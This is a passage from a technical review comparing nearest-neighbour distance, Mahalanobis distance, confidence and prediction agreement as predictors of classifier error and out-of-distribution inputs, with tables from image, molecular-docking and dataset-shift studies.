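B and E are ordinary photographs near the boundary between cats and dogs, and F, H and I are drawings that the network labels correctly. Both kinds of picture are common in practice. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, found that networks mostly confuse two classes in the sparse region between them. That region is only slightly sparser than the rest, so distance does little to reveal these errors. For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the average distance from a test image to its three nearest training images was 4.10 for wrong predictions and 3.99 for right ones. The difference was 9% for a ConvNeXt and under 1% for a MobileNet.

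Detecting foreign inputs and predicting errors become more similar tasks when the foreign inputs belong to new classes. A network trained only on cats and dogs mislabels every horse, so a score that detects horses also detects errors. Distance therefore seems more useful than confidence when many test inputs belong to new classes, but less useful when most are ordinary images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known nearest-neighbour method, which was built to detect foreign inputs. The method scales each image's learned features to unit length, measures the distance to the kth nearest training image, and flags the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images fall below. On ImageNet, the share of foreign images it missed was about 25 percentage points lower than with a strong method based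 on Mahalanobis distance. The threshold depends only on familiar images' distances from the training data, so it flags 5% of familiar images whether or not the network labels them correctly.

### Confidence and distance as detectors of failure

Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on scores from both lines of research. They used six image datasets and several kinds of failure: ordinary mistakes, mistakes on corrupted images, mistakes on unfamiliar subtypes of a known class, and images of new classes. In the tests with new classes, they left out familiar images that the network had misclassified, so that flagging them would not affect a score's results.

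The only distance tested was Mahalanobis distance, measured in the features of a vision transformer (a type of image network) pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares this distance's AUROC for predicting errors with that of a vision transformer's confidence.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 0.87 | 0.82 |
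| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar subtypes | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Wildlife photographs, new species | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 network | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| House numbers, digits left out of training | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Distance predicted error better than the other predictors on most of the tests with new classes, though not on the wildlife photographs. It did worse than they did on all the other tests, and its worst result was on unfamiliar subtypes. In that test, a network is trained on some members of broad categories such as large carnivores and tested on others, so it may label a lion correctly even if its training data contained no lions.

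No score in the study beat simple confidence across the full range of failures. This includes scores from Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. It randomly switches off parts of one network and compares 50 predictions. Jaeger and colleagues expected disagreement among these predictions to work especially well on new classes, where uncertainty should be highest, but they found no such pattern.

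Rounding may have caused some studies to underrate confidence as a predictor of error. A very accurate network often gives its top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happened for 82% of one vision transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions, so confidence could not rank those predictions against each other. The AUROC for predicting errors from confidence was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, which keep more decimal places. A comparison in which distance narrowly beats the confidence of a highly accurate network therefore means little unless the researchers have dealt with rounding.

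Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found in 2025 that class probabilities were still the best guide to ordinary errors. They also traced how the best scores change as foreign images become less similar to the training data. For convolutional networks, scores based on the raw class scores before softmax did best on the most similar foreign images. On less similar ones, scores that compare an image's features with the class means, the decision boundaries or the nearest training images became competitive. For vision transformers, which did not follow this progression, the best scores on foreign images mostly measured how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training data. The study builds on the test framework of Jaeger and colleagues, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

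### Whether these scores can detect foreign inputs at all

Distance usually does best at detecting inputs from a different source, but in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues dispute that it is the right tool for this task. They argue that distance in learned features measures whether those features are unusual, that confidence measures whether the choice of label is difficult, and that neither measures whether an input comes from a different source.

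To separate the causes of failure, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the learned features of both ImageNet pictures and foreign ones. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which foreign inputs will arrive. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets from ImageNet, so the networks had discarded some of the necessary information. Mahalanobis distance did worse than the classifier, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the directions that best revealed a particular foreign set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But those directions made other foreign sets harder to detect, so a developer who does not know how future inputs will differ cannot choose the best distance for them.

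A better model of the training data does not always detect foreign images better. When Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, the fit to the training data got worse but detection of foreign images improved.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, which makes a network unsure about them. Confidence also did poorly at separating these familiar but ambiguous photographs from images unlike the training data, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This matters less for detecting errors, because a network is more likely to be marked wrong on a photograph with several plausible labels.

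The argument also applies to ensembles. As the models in an ensemble are trained on more data of the familiar kind, they converge on the same answers, even for foreign inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues showed this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented its uncertainty by many possible settings of its last layer. Adding training data made it worse at detecting foreign images, until it was barely better than a single model. This is a sound objection to using disagreement to test where an input came from, but not to using it to predict error, because models trained on more data usually make fewer errors too.

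One reply, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), accepts the argument but also reports an error in a widely used benchmark, which had included a class from the training set among the images meant to be unfamiliar. The AUROC for detecting them was 0.326, meaning that the score usually rated them as more familiar than the familiar images. Correcting the error raised the AUROC to 0.911. A low AUROC may therefore result from a mistake in assembling the benchmark.

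How a network is trained also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detection scores on 56 networks with the same design but different training methods. As accuracy on familiar images rises, average detection of foreign images first improves and then gets worse, so the most accurate network does not necessarily give the most useful distances. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the decline comes with training methods that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of images.

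### Using distance and confidence together

A user can combine the two signals. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if it passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence. They tested this on mixtures of familiar and foreign images, where a failure is either a misclassified familiar image or any accepted foreign one.

The table shows the share of accepted predictions that were failures, averaged over all levels of coverage. Distance is measured to the nearest training images in a learned feature space. The ImageNet figures are for a vision transformer.

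| Training set | Foreign images | Confidence | Distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 20.3% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | dissimilar | 36.8% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet | similar | 24.1% | 26.1% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet | dissimilar | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% |

Combining distance with confidence improves on confidence alone in every row. The gain is 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points when the foreign images resemble the training data and 1.9 to 3.3 points when they do not. On ImageNet, distance alone did worse than confidence alone, but adding it to confidence still reduced failures, so the two scores must miss partly different sets of failures.

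These gains are somewhat inflated because, at each level of coverage, Li, Sha and colleagues used the pair of thresholds that gave the fewest failures on the test set itself. With thresholds chosen this way, adding a second score can never make the result worse, and even a useless score could improve it slightly by chance. A user has to choose thresholds beforehand.

Another test used a different familiarity score, based on the network's outputs after limiting unusually large activations. The familiarity and confidence thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-10 as the foreign images and then tested on handwritten digits. Using both thresholds still gave a slightly higher F1 score than using confidence alone (0.260 versus 0.244), where F1 rewards accepting correct predictions and rejecting everything else. Thresholds chosen on the digits themselves would have reached 0.319.

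The labels and outputs of neighbours may be more useful than their distance. Schneider averaged a network's output for a test image with its outputs for the three nearest training images, giving the test image 88% of the weight. On ImageNet, this changed the predicted class for only about 1% of the images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of two small networks from 57.5% to 58.5% and from 50.5% to 52.2%, so the neighbours contained a little information that the networks had not used. These networks were wrong almost half the time, which left many errors to correct. The gain therefore fits the earlier finding that comparing neighbours with the prediction, as the trust score does, helps less as networks become more accurate.

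The case for distance is stronger when a model predicts a quantity rather than a class, because such a model often has no equivalent of a class probability. The alternatives then require extra training, of either an ensemble or an extra output that estimates the error. Distance does not always predict error better than these alternatives, as Hirschfeld and colleagues found for molecules.

### Agreement among 25 predicted poses

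Co-folding models, which predict how a small molecule binds to a protein, allow a direct comparison of all these signals except ensembles. For each complex, the Runs N' Poses benchmark has 25 sampled poses, the model's confidence in each, and the complex's similarity to the training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement among the 25 poses predicts accuracy better than confidence or similarity does.

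A model's confidence hardly helped in choosing among its own poses. Picking the pose with the highest confidence gave a correct answer in 60.4% of cases, compared with 58.6% for picking one at random. In about three quarters of the cases, the 25 poses were either all correct or all wrong, so no method of choosing could have made a difference. A chemist therefore mainly needs to know whether to trust the whole set.

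Their measure of agreement is a nearest-neighbour distance in which the neighbours are the model's other predictions instead of training examples. For each pose, take the distances d to the three closest other poses, and count anything above 2 ångströms as 2. Then

agreement = 1 − average of (d / 2 ångströms),

with the average taken over all 25 poses. A pose whose three closest neighbours are at 0.2, 0.4 and 3 ångströms has penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so it contributes 0.57. The score is 1 if every pose has three identical copies and 0 if no two poses are within 2 ångströms of each other.

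The table shows how well each score separated correct from incorrect top-ranked poses, averaged over seven models. A pose had to be accurate and physically possible to count as correct.

| Score | AUROC | Requires the true pose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 25 poses | 0.87 | no |
| Similarity of pose and pocket to the training data | 0.77 | yes |
| Model's confidence in the contact between ligand and protein | 0.76 | no |
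| Fingerprint overlap with training ligands | 0.69 | no |
| Sequence identity with training proteins | 0.58 | no |

Agreement was the best predictor at both extremes. The top-ranked pose was correct in 96% of the tenth of cases with the highest agreement and in 6% of the tenth with the lowest. For confidence, the figures were 92% and 27%. The exact formula for agreement hardly matters, since the smallest distance between any two of the 25 poses had an AUROC of 0.85. Averaging agreement with confidence also gave 0.85, slightly less than agreement alone.

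The measure of similarity to the training data did worse even though it had the unfair advantage of using the true pose. Broster and colleagues suggest that any such measure requires people to choose which resemblances matter, while a model may rely on patterns that nobody has thought to measure. Agreement reflects whatever the model has learned, and it can differ between two models trained on the same data.

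Agreement and similarity have a rank correlation of 0.50. To test whether agreement helps predict correctness beyond what similarity predicts, Broster and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups by similarity to the training data. Within each group, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.81 and 0.86, so agreement distinguished right from wrong predictions even among complexes similarly close to the training data. Of the 205 top-ranked poses with high agreement and low similarity, 82% were correct, compared with only 31% of the 212 with low agreement and high similarity.

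This is good evidence that agreement predicts accuracy beyond what similarity predicts. The study does not show whether similarity still helps once a chemist knows the agreement, because it did not fit a model with both scores or compare similarity among cases with equal agreement. The overlap suggests that the spread of the poses already reflects at least part of what similarity measures.

Agreement and accuracy are linked partly by definition, since 25 poses that are all within 2 ångströms of the truth cannot be very far from each other. But the correct sets were much tighter than this requires, with an average distance between poses of 0.30 ångströms, compared with 3.11 in sets where every pose was wrong. A model could still repeat one wrong pose 25 times. In one case, the model Chai-1 had an agreement score of 0.885 with no correct poses, although its poses were just outside the limit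 for success.

In other fields, agreement between predictions may be an even worse guide to error on unfamiliar inputs. Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, trained a generative model to simulate magnetised fluids and tested it on a type of vortex unlike its training data. Methods based on the spread of repeated samples ranked this vortex as more trustworthy than familiar flows. Scheinker's alternative uses one model trained to run both forwards and backwards in time. The model simulates several steps ahead and then returns to the start, and the gap between the result and the original state is measured. On new examples of familiar flows, the rank correlation between this gap and the true error was 0.91 to 0.98 for simulations of equal length. The gap also identified the unfamiliar vortex with an AUROC of 0.98. A small gap does not prove that a simulation is accurate, because the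 forward and backward errors can cancel.

### Distances between whole datasets

Sometimes a developer wants to estimate a model's average accuracy on a new collection of unlabeled inputs, such as images from another hospital. The natural distance to use is the one between the training set and the whole test set.

The Fréchet distance summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features. With one feature, its square is

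(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

With several features, the first term becomes the squared distance between the mean vectors, and a similar expression with covariance matrices replaces the second. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero even if their shapes differ. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect such differences. It uses a similarity that is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 with distance:

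discrepancy² = average similarity within the training set + average similarity within the test set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both kinds of distance, along with two that use class labels, to sort foreign image sets into near, middle and far. They measured the distances in features from CLIP. The datasets ranked similarly across three versions of CLIP, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for most of the measures. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that these distances need not match the failures of a particular classifier.

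Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tested whether a dataset's distance from the training set predicts a classifier's accuracy. They made many new test sets from one labelled set by rotating the images, changing their size and replacing their backgrounds. These changes don't affect the labels, so they could measure accuracy on every new set. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the Fréchet distance from the training set grew. They then used models fitted on these artificial sets to estimate accuracy on real, unlabelled datasets, with promising results.

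Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared artificial changes with natural ones, such as video frames and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Neither Fréchet distance nor maximum mean discrepancy gave reliable estimates of accuracy. A simpler method did better, namely subtracting the drop in average confidence from the known accuracy:

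estimated accuracy = accuracy on familiar data − (average confidence on familiar data − average confidence on new data).

On several difficult natural shifts, this reduced the error of the estimates by almost half.

An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a network separates two equally common classes by shape, with its boundary at 0. Shape values have a mean of −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Brightness does not affect the network's predictions. The table shows the effect of brightening every test image by 3 units or raising every shape value by 1.

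| Test set | Squared Fréchet distance | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Brighter by 3 | 9 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Shape values higher by 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 93.6% |

The brighter set is farther from the training data, but only the change in shape increases error, because it moves one class onto the decision boundary. Distance would therefore rank the two sets wrongly. If all the test sets differed only in shape, by varying amounts, accuracy would fall steadily with distance, much as it did in Deng and Zheng's experiment. They made their artificial test sets by applying changes from a fixed list to the same images. Natural datasets differ in many ways at once, and each difference can add to the distance without adding much to the error.

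Average confidence ranks the sets correctly because it depends only on features that the network uses. But it predicts an accuracy of 93.6% for the last set, and the true accuracy is 75%. Many of the images that have crossed the boundary are now well inside the wrong class, and the network assigns them high confidence. A developer could correct the estimate by measuring how much accuracy falls for a given drop in confidence on other labelled datasets, as long as the new data differ from the training data in a similar way.
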